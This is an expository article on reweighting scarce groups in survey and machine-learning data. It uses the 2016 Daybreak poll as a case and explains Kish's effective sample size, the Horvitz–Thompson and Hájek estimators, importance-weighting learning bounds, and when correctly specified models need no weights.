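# Reweighting scarce groups in training data and its cost in variance

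## What reweighting a scarce group means

Reweighting corrects a data set whose mix of cases differs from the mix the analyst cares about. The analyst assigns each example a weight and multiplies the example's contribution to an average by that weight. This increases the influence of groups with too few examples and reduces that of groups with too many. Survey statisticians reweight respondents, and machine-learning practitioners reweight training examples. When a group supplies only a few examples, however, each one gets a large weight, so anything unusual about those examples carries over into the result.

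Reweighting a scarce group can let one respondent shift the group's estimate substantially, as happened in a 2016 US election poll. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran a daily tracking poll, Daybreak, that generally had Donald Trump ahead while other major surveys had Hillary Clinton ahead. According to USC Dornsife, the part of the university in charge, the pollsters questioned a panel of about 3,000 people week after week. They weighted the answers to match census figures on traits such as race and gender, as well as the result of the 2012 election. The panel held very few young Black men, and one of them, a 19-year-old from Illinois, supported Trump. Nate Cohn reported in the New York Times that this man at times carried 30 times the weight of the average respondent, and that he alone had put Trump in double digits among Black voters. The statistician Andrew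 Gelman (2016) quotes the passage in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*.

The Los Angeles Times, in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, disputed that he explained the poll's lean. When he took part, he often moved Trump's overall figure by less than a point. Another heavily weighted respondent, also a young Black man, backed Clinton and pushed the results the other way. Dropping the weight on recalled 2012 votes generally made a difference of one to two points, enough to turn a Trump lead into a Clinton lead in three of the poll's first 14 weeks.

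The arithmetic supports the newspaper's account. Among 3,000 respondents, a person with 30 times the average weight holds 1% of the total weight. With the race near 45 to 45, removing him lowers Trump's national share by a little over half a point and his margin by about one point. His effect is much larger within a subgroup. If Black respondents carry 12% of the total weight, he holds a twelfth of theirs.

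Arie Kapteyn, who directed the research centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to trim, or cap, large weights. Kapteyn argued that trimming might have left the weighted sample short of young people and African Americans, whereas the full weights gave an unbiased, if possibly noisier, estimate. Gelman rejected the word "unbiased", and the election result supported that objection. The final forecast had Trump winning the national vote by 3 points, and he lost it by 2. According to the Los Angeles Times' post-mortem, *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017), the panel held too many rural voters because the pollsters had drawn equally from all ZIP codes, and rural ZIP codes have fewer residents. The weights covered age, ethnicity and gender but not rurality. Once the pollsters added it, the same answers put Clinton one point ahead. Leaving out rurality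 therefore caused a bigger error than the noise added by the man from Illinois.

### Groups, distributions and loss

In machine learning, training examples take the place of the respondents, and a model takes the place of the estimate. A group is a part of the population that an analyst defines by a label (the answer the model should predict), an attribute (some other property of the case), or both, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Change is Hard*. Groups can be very small. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of 4,795 bird photographs in which only 56 show a waterbird against a land background. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

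The training distribution gives the probability of each kind of case in the training data. The target distribution is the mix of cases on which the model is meant to do well. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training searches for the model with the lowest average loss. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many imaginary repetitions of the data collection. Variance measures how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next.

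One example will serve throughout. A developer has 10,000 training examples, of which 100 come from the scarce group and 9,900 from the common one. In the target distribution the two groups are equally frequent. Suppose a model errs on 5% of common cases and 35% of scarce ones. Its average error is 5.3% on the training mix and 20% on the target. With two groups, the change in average loss is the change in the scarce group's share multiplied by the difference between the group losses, here 0.49 × 30 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*

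A 2026 paper proves a version of this result for any number of groups. It shows that the damage depends on how far the proportions move, how unequal the group losses are, and whether the shift increases the share of groups the model performs badly on.

This calculation assumes a subpopulation shift, in which groups become more or less common but the distribution of data within each group stays the same. Label shift is the special case in which the label alone defines the groups, so the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same.

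The Daybreak poll violated the assumption of stable groups. Its weights could restore the right number of white women in their thirties, but too many of those in the panel were rural, and rural women voted differently. Changing the weight of the whole group could not correct the mix of rural and non-rural women within it.

### Why the weights work

Write p(z) for the probability of a case z in the training distribution, q(z) for its probability in the target distribution, and L(z) for the loss of some fixed model on that case. The importance weight is w(z) = q(z)/p(z). The weighted average loss over the training distribution is then

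Σ p(z) · w(z) · L(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · L(z) = Σ q(z) · L(z).

The training probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average loss on the target. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

Under subpopulation shift, the weight for each case is its group's target share divided by the group's training share, a formula that *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) also derives. This is because the probability of a case is its group's share times the probability of the case within the group, and the second factor is the same in both distributions, so it cancels too. In the running example, a scarce case gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and a common case gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, so one scarce case counts as much as 99 common ones.

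The identity requires every case that can occur in the target to have a positive probability in training. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) states this overlap condition along with the identity. Suppose the scarce group had no chance of entering the data. Its weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and choosing some large number instead would not help, because the training sum contains no scarce case to multiply. Every training case would be a common one with a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the sum would equal half the common group's loss. Two models that agree on the common cases would then score the same, even if one got every scarce case right and the other got every one wrong.

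A group can also be missing from a sample by chance. If its true share is one in a thousand, about 60% of samples of 500 will contain none of its members. The identity still holds on average over repeated samples, but that doesn't help a developer who has only one sample. Yang and colleagues included image data in which the smallest group has no training examples. Across the data sets with unseen attributes, neither balanced sampling nor reweighting beat ordinary training.

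The remedy for a missing group is to collect data on it, or to use outside knowledge of how it resembles the others. The Daybreak pollsters collected data by giving tablets and internet service to recruited households that had no connection. Otherwise the online panel would have left those households out, and the pollsters could not have learned how they meant to vote by reweighting the connected ones.

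### The survey form and the training form

Survey statisticians reach the same weights from the other end. They start from the inclusion probability, the chance that a given member of the population enters the sample, and weight each respondent by its inverse. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, read the weight as the number of people for whom the respondent stands. In a population of N people, with y for a respondent's answer and π for the inclusion probability, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the population mean is

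(1/N) · Σ y/π, summed over the sample.

The weighted sum is unbiased if every π is above zero, which is the overlap condition again. Each person enters the sum with probability π and contributes y/π when included, so their expected contribution is y.

The Hájek estimator replaces N with the sum of the weights in the sample:

(Σ y/π) / (Σ 1/π).

Suppose the sample in the running example comes from a population of one million, half in each group. A scarce member has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection and so a weight of 5,000; a common member's weight is about 50.5. Dividing both by 100, the ratio of population to sample, gives the importance weights 50 and 0.505. If the sample happens to contain 120 scarce members instead of 100, with the usual 9,900 common ones, the weights add up to 1.1 million. If everyone in the population gives the answer 1, Horvitz–Thompson then returns 1.1 and Hájek returns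 1.

The Hájek estimator is more stable but not exactly unbiased, although its error vanishes as the sample grows. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) suggests Hájek weights for cases where very small inclusion probabilities make some inverses large. When the designer fixes the number drawn from each group in advance and samples at random within it, the weights always sum to N. The two estimators then coincide, as Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017) show in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*.

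In machine learning the quantity to average is the loss. With n training examples, the developer picks the model that minimises

(1/n) · Σ w · L, summed over the training examples.

Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2016), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, put a classifier's errors in place of the survey answers and call the result the Horvitz–Thompson risk. In the running example, the 100 scarce examples contribute 100 × 50/10,000, or one half, of the total weight, and the 9,900 common examples contribute the other half. The weighted loss is therefore the plain average of the two group losses, as the target requires.

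Half of the objective's total weight now falls on 100 examples. If five of them are mislabeled, those five carry 2.5% of the total weight, compared with 0.05% under equal weighting. Clémençon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of models trained this way. Its leading term grows with the square root of the largest weight, so a largest weight of 50 makes the term about seven times as large as it would be for an equal-probability sample. The actual loss of precision can be smaller than the bound suggests, and the effective sample size measures it more directly.

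A second limitation is that the identity holds for a fixed model, chosen without looking at the data. Training uses the data to choose the model, which can then fit chance features of the heavily weighted examples. As Holstege and colleagues argue, full weights can therefore give an unbiased estimate of each candidate model's target loss and still lead to a worse choice than milder weights would.

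### Two aims that call for different weights

Everything so far assumes that the target is stated and the goal is low average loss on it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical risk model whose training data come from academic hospitals. A minority group makes up 10% of those data and 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. A census or a policy decision can supply the 30%, which gives weights of 3 for the minority and about 0.78 for everyone else.

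Often nobody knows what mix of groups a model will encounter in the future. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives this uncertainty as the reason to aim at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Lowering the largest group loss therefore lowers the highest loss that any mixture can produce.

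The aims can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model A errs on 4% of common cases and 30% of scarce ones, while model B errs on 14% and 22%. Model A has the lower error on the half-and-half target, 17% against 18%, but model B has the lower error on the worst group, 22% against 30%. Choosing B means accepting many more errors in the common group, which may be right for a diagnostic tool that must be safe for everyone but wasteful where the mix of groups is known and stable.

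For the first aim, group frequencies determine the weights, before any adjustment for noise. For the second, the weights also depend on how hard each group is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, weights that make all groups count equally, and a method that shifts weight towards high-loss groups throughout training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with equal group weights and 88.9% with the shifting weights. On MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, equal group weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), and the shifting weights reached 77.7%.

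They also asked whether fixed weights could always reproduce the worst-group solution. Such weights exist for convex losses, which have a single valley, but finding them requires solving the worst-group problem first. They may not exist for neural networks, whose losses have many valleys. In a small counterexample with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a model whose worst-case loss is 1.0.

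## How much effective data is left after weighting

Whatever the purpose of the weights, unequal weights make the result noisier than one would expect from the number of examples. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for this loss of precision in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. The formula uses only the weights, so a developer can apply it before training.

### Kish's formula

Suppose each of n examples has a fixed weight w and a value y, which could be a respondent's answer or the loss of a fixed model. Suppose also that the values are independent and equally noisy, each with variance σ². The weighted mean is Σwy / Σw. Multiplying a value by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent values add up. The weighted mean therefore has variance

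σ² · Σw² / (Σw)².

A plain average of m examples has variance σ²/m. Equating the two and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw².

The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, or n · Σw² / (Σw)². That is the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. Since the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance,

design effect = 1 + cv²,

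where cv, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Equal weights have a cv of zero and a design effect of 1.

Because the formula squares the weights, a few large ones can cause most of the loss. The Daybreak respondent with 30 times the average weight would have cut the effective sample from 3,000 to about 2,340 even if the other 2,999 panel members had all had equal weights.

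In the running example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 252,500. The 100 scarce examples have a weight of 50 each, so they account for 250,000 of the sum of squares. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 252,500, or about 396, and the design effect is about 25. Random error is therefore about five times what it would be with 10,000 equally weighted examples.

The result is close to four times the size of the scarce group, and the reason is easier to see with the groups written out. With s scarce examples, c common examples and a target share a for the scarce group, Kish's formula becomes

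effective sample size = 1 / (a²/s + (1 − a)²/c).

As c grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches s/a². For a target share of one half, that ceiling is 4s, or 400 here.

| Scarce examples | Common examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 360 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 396 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 398 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | just under 400 |
| 200 | 9,900 | 784 |

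Adding another 9,900 common examples raises the effective sample size by two, while adding another 100 scarce examples nearly doubles it. This is the basic argument for collecting more of the scarce group where possible.

Milder corrections lose much less effective data. In Asiaee and Aryan's hospital example, where a minority makes up 10% of the data and 30% of the target, the design effect is 1.44, so 10,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 6,900.

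### The estimate for the scarce group alone

Every example in the scarce group has the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the group's weighted mean. The estimate for that group still comes from the same 100 examples. Weighting changes how much the group counts in the overall average, but it adds no information about the group.

The effective sample size of 396 is larger than the scarce group's 100 examples because it applies to the target average, which is half the scarce group's average plus half the common group's. Halving the scarce group's average divides its variance by four, and the common group's half adds almost no variance.

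Suppose the developer has a separate test set with the same make-up, and a model that errs on 35% of scarce cases and 5% of common ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 4.8 percentage points for the scarce group, 0.2 points for the common group, and 2.4 points for an average that weights the two groups equally. Reporting only this average would make the scarce group's result look twice as precise as it is.

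This example also breaks Kish's assumption that every outcome has the same variance. A right-or-wrong outcome with error rate e has variance e(1 − e), which is 0.2275 for the scarce group and 0.0475 for the common one, so the examples with large weights have nearly five times the variance of the rest. The effective sample size of 396 is therefore too high, because a random sample from the target would need only about 281 cases to reach the same precision.

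### When weights and outcomes go together

Kish's derivation also treats the weights as unrelated to the values. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, call the formula a good approximation when the variable behind the weights is only weakly associated with the outcome. They add that it measures only variance, not the reduction in bias that is the main reason for weighting. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived the formula from a statistical model and concluded that it can serve as a conservative value, meaning that it tends to overstate the loss. That conclusion depends on the model, and the formula can understate the loss when the scarce group is noisy, as in the example above.

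Kish's formula can indicate a loss of precision when there is none. Suppose three firms have sales of 10, 20 and 70, and an auditor estimates the total by drawing one firm, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate divides the drawn firm's sales by its probability, which gives 100 every time, so the variance is zero. But the weights are 10, 5 and 1.4, so over many such draws Kish's formula would give a design effect of about 1.8. Chen and colleagues state the general result that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is perfect when outcomes are proportional to inclusion probabilities, however unequal the weights.

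Auditors don't know the outcomes in advance, but last year's sales are often a good guide. Choosing probabilities unrelated to the outcome is dangerous. The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated this in 1971 with a story about a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random sample, so they compromise by giving Sambo a selection probability of 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants a probability of 1/4,900.

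They draw Sambo, as expected. The owner plans to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimator multiplies it by 100/99, so its estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If they had drawn the huge Jumbo instead, the estimator would have multiplied his weight by 4,900.

The estimator is still unbiased. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes in 99 cases out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the remaining one, which averages to 200. Its standard deviation is about 1,950 tonnes. Kish's formula does not reflect this variance, because a sample of one always has an effective size of one. The Hájek estimator avoids these extreme estimates and gives the owner's answer, 50 times Sambo's weight.

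Kish's formula can show a loss of precision where unequal selection produced a gain. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* (Henry and Valliant) tested the formula on 2007 tax returns from US tax-exempt organisations. The study built an artificial population of 50,000 returns and drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes, with selection probabilities proportional to the square root of an organisation's assets. For total liabilities, the true design effect was about 0.5, meaning that unequal selection had halved the variance. Kish's formula overstated the design effect by almost 160%, which implies a value near 1.3, or a moderate increase in variance.

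They then calibrated the weights so that the weighted number of organisations, total assets and total revenue matched the known population figures. The design effect for liabilities fell to about 0.42. Expenses had a correlation of 0.99 with revenue, so the known totals largely determined total expenses. The design effect for expenses fell to 0.02, which means 500 returns gave roughly the precision of 25,000 drawn at random without calibration.

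Henry and Valliant's own measure accounts for this by combining the weights with the part of the outcome that the calibration variables leave unexplained, and with the correlation between the two. For liabilities, it came within about 6% of the true value at the smallest sample size and within 2% at the larger ones. Without the correlation terms, it was too high by 83% or more, which suggests that this correlation is much of what Kish's formula misses.

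In a second test, they took 21,588 people from a US health survey as the population and estimated how many received Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They started from equal weights and adjusted them to match the known sizes of 15 groups defined by age and ethnicity. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 9% in samples of 500 and 12% in samples of 1,000, even though Kish's formula counts any inequality in the weights as a loss.

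Group weights in machine learning can gain in the same way, but only to the extent that group membership predicts the loss. In the running example, membership explains about 14% of the variance in errors on the target. The figure of 281 already includes the resulting gain, which cannot make up for weights that differ by a factor of 99.

Design effects do not transfer well, either. A United Nations handbook chapter by Lê and co-authors warns survey designers against reusing a design effect from an earlier survey, because it combines the effects of clustering, unequal selection and several adjustments. For the same reason, the design effect in the tax data differs between liabilities and expenses, even though the weights are the same.

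### From survey variance to learning bounds

Machine-learning theory arrives at the same quantity from the error of a trained model. With p and q as before, the mean squared importance weight is

d = Σ p · (q/p)² = Σ q²/p.

The logarithm of d is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how much two distributions differ. Because importance weights have a mean of 1 over the training distribution, d is also the design effect that Kish's formula approaches in large samples. In the running example, d is 0.25/0.01 + 0.25/0.99, again about 25.

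Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), used d to limit how far a model's weighted training loss can fall below its true loss on the target. Suppose a developer chooses among H candidate models, losses lie between 0 and 1, and no weight exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

target loss ≤ weighted training loss + √(2d · k / n) + 2M · k / (3n), where k = log H + log(1/δ).

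The proof starts with one model, whose weighted loss on a single example has a variance of at most d and never exceeds M. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, uses these two bounds to limit the chance of a large error in estimating the model's loss. Adding up these limits over all H candidate models gives the log H term.

Since n/d is the effective sample size, the square-root term is the same as for an unweighted sample of 396. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound permits a gap of about 35 percentage points, compared with 6 points for 10,000 examples drawn from the target. The leading term grows with the square root of the mean squared weight, which is a factor of 5 here. The bound by Clémençon and colleagues uses the largest weight instead, which gives a factor of 7.

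Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on d is not just a result of a pessimistic upper bound for this kind of estimate. Under mild conditions on the weights, and if the candidate models include one that is always wrong, there is a fixed positive probability that some candidate's weighted loss differs from its target loss by at least √((d − 1)/(4n)).

Weights that depend on continuous inputs can also easily have no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and means 0.05 apart. The weight grows without limit in the tail, yet d is about 1.0025, so 10,000 examples are still worth about 9,975. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues proved a second bound that needs only a finite d. It shrinks more slowly as the number of examples n grows, at a rate of n^(-3/8) instead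 of n^(-1/2).

Weighting works poorly when the target distribution is much wider than the training distribution. In one of their experiments, the training distribution had 0.3 times the spread of the target, which makes d infinite, and the weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. A few extreme points had such large weights that they largely determined which classifier was chosen. When the training distribution had 0.75 times the target's spread, the classifier learned quickly.

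### A different threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that the variance is often the wrong guide to how much data an analyst needs. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w over the target distribution. Their main result is that a sample of roughly exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate weighted average.

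*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms before averaging reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. It also notes that exp(KL) never exceeds d, while d can be larger by any amount. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with counts of heads in coin tosses. For 100 tosses, with a fair coin in training and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time in the target, exp(KL) is about 3,700 and d is about 2.8 million. Most of d comes from outcomes with enormous weights that hardly ever occur, even in the target.

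In the running example, exp(KL) is only about 5, and nobody can learn about a group that makes up 1% of the data from five examples. The threshold is shorthand for a more careful theorem, as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also stresses. If n = exp(KL + t), the average error is at most a constant times

e^(−t/4) + 2 · √(probability, under the target, that log w exceeds KL + t/2).

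The second term is small at modest t only if log w stays near its average. That tends to happen in large systems, where log w is a sum of many small contributions. With one scarce group, log w takes two values, 3.9 and −0.7, each with probability one half, and the second term does not vanish until n reaches about 500. Kish's formula is therefore the more useful guide for a single scarce group, while exp(KL) matters more when many small differences between training and target add up.

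The two approaches also differ on infinite variance. Weighted averages can converge without a finite mean squared weight, which *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives as a requirement for a weighted classifier to converge. *Beyond exponential tilting* describes a case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, so the theorem still guarantees convergence. However, the analyst loses tight control of the error. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that heavy-tailed weights rule out bounds stronger than polynomial ones, and under a polynomial bound the chance of a large error falls only slowly.

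Chatterjee and Diaconis also object that any check that uses only the sampled weights, including Kish's formula, can miss a large weight that the sample happens not to contain. In a version of their example, the training distribution gives a million points equal probability, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that point. Every sampled weight is then 0.5, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000, even though the sample misses over half of the target's probability. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5, when importance weights should average about 1. Rescaling them to average 1, a common step before training, removes this sign.

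### Models with many parameters

Kish's formula concerns one average, and a model has many parameters. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, apply the formula to model fitting under the name "effective data size". They also give a result for each parameter. In large samples, the variance of the fitted parameters is

I⁻¹ J I⁻¹ / n.

Here J is the average of w² times the squared gradient, where the gradient measures how much an example's loss changes as each parameter changes. I is the average of w times the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. With several parameters, both are matrices. A large weight therefore adds noise only to the parameters that the example affects.

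No single effective sample size describes a real model, because it mixes parameters that matter only for scarce cases, only for common cases, or for both. Suppose noise and curvature are equal throughout. In the running example, the formula then gives a parameter used only for scarce cases the precision of 100 examples, and one used only for common cases the precision of 9,900. Weighting changes neither, because the examples each one depends on all have the same weight. In a simpler model with a single parameter shared by both groups, that parameter has the precision of 396 examples.

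The formula assumes a fixed number of parameters, a growing sample and one best setting. Large neural networks can have more parameters than training examples and many settings that fit equally well. The bound of Cortes and colleagues is too loose to help. A model with 1,000 parameters stored in 32 bits each has 2 to the power 32,000 possible settings. With an effective sample of 396, the bound's square-root term alone is above 10, and with 10,000 unweighted examples it is still about 2. The loss cannot exceed 1, so neither value limits the trained model's loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) derives a bound for networks that depends on the weights together with model complexity and the margin, the distance by which the model separates the classes, so weight inequality alone does not determine it.

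An effective sample size of 396 therefore doesn't mean a network will perform as if it had been trained on only 396 examples. Common cases can still help it learn features that both groups share. In the bird data of Sagawa and colleagues, for example, a network can learn what a waterbird's beak looks like from photographs of waterbirds on water. But it can learn how waterbirds look against a land background only from the 56 photographs of them on land, and full weights don't increase that number.

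## Deciding whether the model needs weights

In the running example, full weights remove most of the developer's effective data, and some models gain nothing from them. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out in 2000 which models these are. He studied covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, and models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

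The effect of weights depends on whether the model is well specified, as Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true relation between inputs and outcomes. In that case, no weighted version of maximum likelihood has lower variance in large samples than the ordinary one, so weights only add noise. If no setting matches, the model is misspecified, and the weights change which approximation it learns.

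### A straight line with and without weights

Suppose an input x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the true outcome is x². The 9,900 common cases are split evenly between 0 and 1, and the 100 scarce cases between 2 and 3. In the target, all four values are equally frequent. The developer fits a straight line by least squares, which is the same as maximum likelihood when the noise follows a bell curve. Without noise, the two fits are:

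| Input x | True outcome | Line without weights | Line with full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.80 | 8 |

The unweighted line, with a slope of 1.31, is nearly right for the common cases but misses by 5.2 at x = 3. The weighted line, with a slope of 3, misses by exactly 1 everywhere. Weighting reduces the average squared error on the target from 7.3 to 1 but raises it on the training mix from 0.17 to 1. More data would not make the lines converge, because each is already the best straight line for its own mix of inputs.

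Suppose the true relation is a straight line and the outcomes have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both fits then estimate the same line. Averaged over the target, the expected squared distance between the fitted line and the true one is 0.0009 without weights and 0.0051 with them, almost six times as much. For a fit to 10,000 cases drawn from the target, it would be 0.0002. The weighted fit's error is 25 times that, which is the design effect from the previous section, and the unweighted fit's error is about 4 times that. The weighted fit does worse because the common cases also contain information about the line, and full weights discard most of it.

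Few relationships are exactly linear, but a slightly wrong model can still do better without weights when data are few. If the true relationship is a straight line plus c · x², the unweighted line's extra error on the target grows with c². When the scarce group makes up 1% of the examples, weighting reduces the total error on the target only if c exceeds about 0.026 with 10,000 examples, or about 0.08 with 1,000.

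### Why a correct model does not need weights

Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why reweighting the inputs does not change the best parameters. At any single input, the true parameters give the outcomes an average log-probability at least as high as any other parameters do, because the difference is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Since this holds at every input, it also holds for every mix of inputs, so the training loss and the target loss have the same best parameters.

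Shimodaira compared only weighted versions of maximum likelihood, and only in large samples. Ge and colleagues extended the result to finite samples and to all possible methods. They showed that, once the sample is large enough, the unweighted fit's extra loss on the target is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor times

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information on the training and target distributions, meaning the average curvature of the loss at the true parameters. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the fitted parameters are, and I_T measures how much errors in them raise the loss on the target. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. In the straight-line example the trace is 8.6, and dividing it by 10,000 gives the 0.0009 above. The corresponding figure for the weighted fit is 50.5. Ge and colleagues also proved that no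 method can improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor across all nearby true parameters.

Unlike most results on importance weighting, their result does not limit how large the weights can be. A correctly specified linear regression without weights would have only about 11 times its usual extra error under the shift that made the weighted classifier of Cortes and colleagues fail.

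Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can represent so many relations that they are approximately well specified. But their theorem requires enough data for the number of parameters and, in its main form, a loss with a single minimum. A network large enough to represent almost anything usually violates both conditions, so the theorem doesn't show whether such a network needs weights.

For misspecified models, they proved that in some cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong parameters while the weighted fit converges to the right ones. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires the weights to have an upper bound. Their proof that weighting is the best possible method covers only a specially constructed example, so the theoretical support for weighting a misspecified model is weaker than the support for leaving a correct one unweighted.

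### When more than the inputs shift

These results assume that group membership does not help predict the outcome once the inputs are known. Suppose that, for the same inputs, the average outcome is 10 in the common group and 20 in the scarce one, and that the model does not receive the group as an input. With the usual 99-to-1 mix, the unweighted model predicts 10.1 for everyone. With full weights it predicts 15, which is the best single prediction for the target but is 5 away from each group's average. If the developer adds the group as an input, the model can predict 10 and 20 without weights.

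The developer can't add the group as an input when the label defines the group, because the label is what the model has to predict. For an input equally typical of both labels, the scarce label might have a probability of 1% in training and 50% in the target. Even a perfectly specified unweighted model would learn 1%, which is wrong for the target. The developer can instead use weights or correct the model's output. Multiplying the predicted odds of the scarce label by 99 turns 1% into 50%. This correction works if the model's probabilities are accurate for the training mix and each label has the same distribution of inputs in training and in the target.

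*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) questions whether analysts should correct every difference in the mix of patients. One hospital may have older patients because it specialises in treating them, but hospitals also differ through many small accidents of referral and recruitment. The paper models these accidents as random changes in how often each combination of traits and outcome occurs. Under this model, weights that match patients' traits adjust for chance differences in those traits without removing the chance differences in outcomes.

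One study compared ways to estimate the average outcome at a new site. When the whole shift between sites is random, blending the predicted outcomes of both sites' patients has no larger variance in large samples than using weights that match the traits exactly. For shifts that are partly systematic, the study combines the two methods. Across three multi-site data sets, its estimators had lower mean squared error than the weighting methods they were compared with.

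In their model, random shifts move every trait by a similar amount relative to its spread, so developers can check for them by comparing how far different traits moved. In the running example, the scarce group's share rises from 1% to 50%, or 4.9 standard deviations of group membership in the training data. Unless unrelated traits moved by similarly large amounts, this shift is systematic, and the argument against weighting does not apply.

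### Flexible models

A flexible model is less likely to be misspecified, so theorists have studied whether weights still help it. Much of this work concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts the outcome for a new input from the outcomes of similar training inputs and penalises rough functions. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) assumed that the method can represent the true relation and that no importance weight exceeds some number B. They showed that the unweighted version then achieves the best possible worst-case error, up to a logarithmic factor, if the developer chooses the right penalty.

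Choosing the penalty requires knowing B but not the individual weights. The larger B is, the smaller the penalty should be. For a model with D features and noise variance σ², the bound on squared error is proportional to

σ² · B · D · log n / n.

With B = 50, 10,000 examples count as roughly 200 in this bound. This is lower than the effective sample size of 396 because the bound covers the worst shift with a largest weight of 50.

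Ma and colleagues also studied a fit that minimises the unweighted training error among all functions no rougher than the true function. This works as well as the penalised version when there is no shift. Under some shifts in which B grows like n^(2/3), however, its worst-case error never shrinks, while the error of the penalised version falls at least as fast as n^(−2/9). A developer who leaves out the weights therefore still can't ignore the target. A penalty tuned on the training mix will tend to be too strong for it.

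When the weights have no maximum but their mean square V² is finite, Ma and colleagues do use weights, but cap them at √(n · V²). Without a maximum, the training data may barely cover some of the ways the function can vary on the target, and weights correct for this. In the running example, the cap would be about 500, ten times the largest weight, so it would not change any of the weights.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the model can represent the true function. As data accumulate, the fit approaches the closest function the model can represent, and the weights determine the mix of inputs on which closeness is measured. The paper's error bound for incorrect weights includes the distance between that function and the one that is closest on the target inputs. More data cannot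 reduce this distance.

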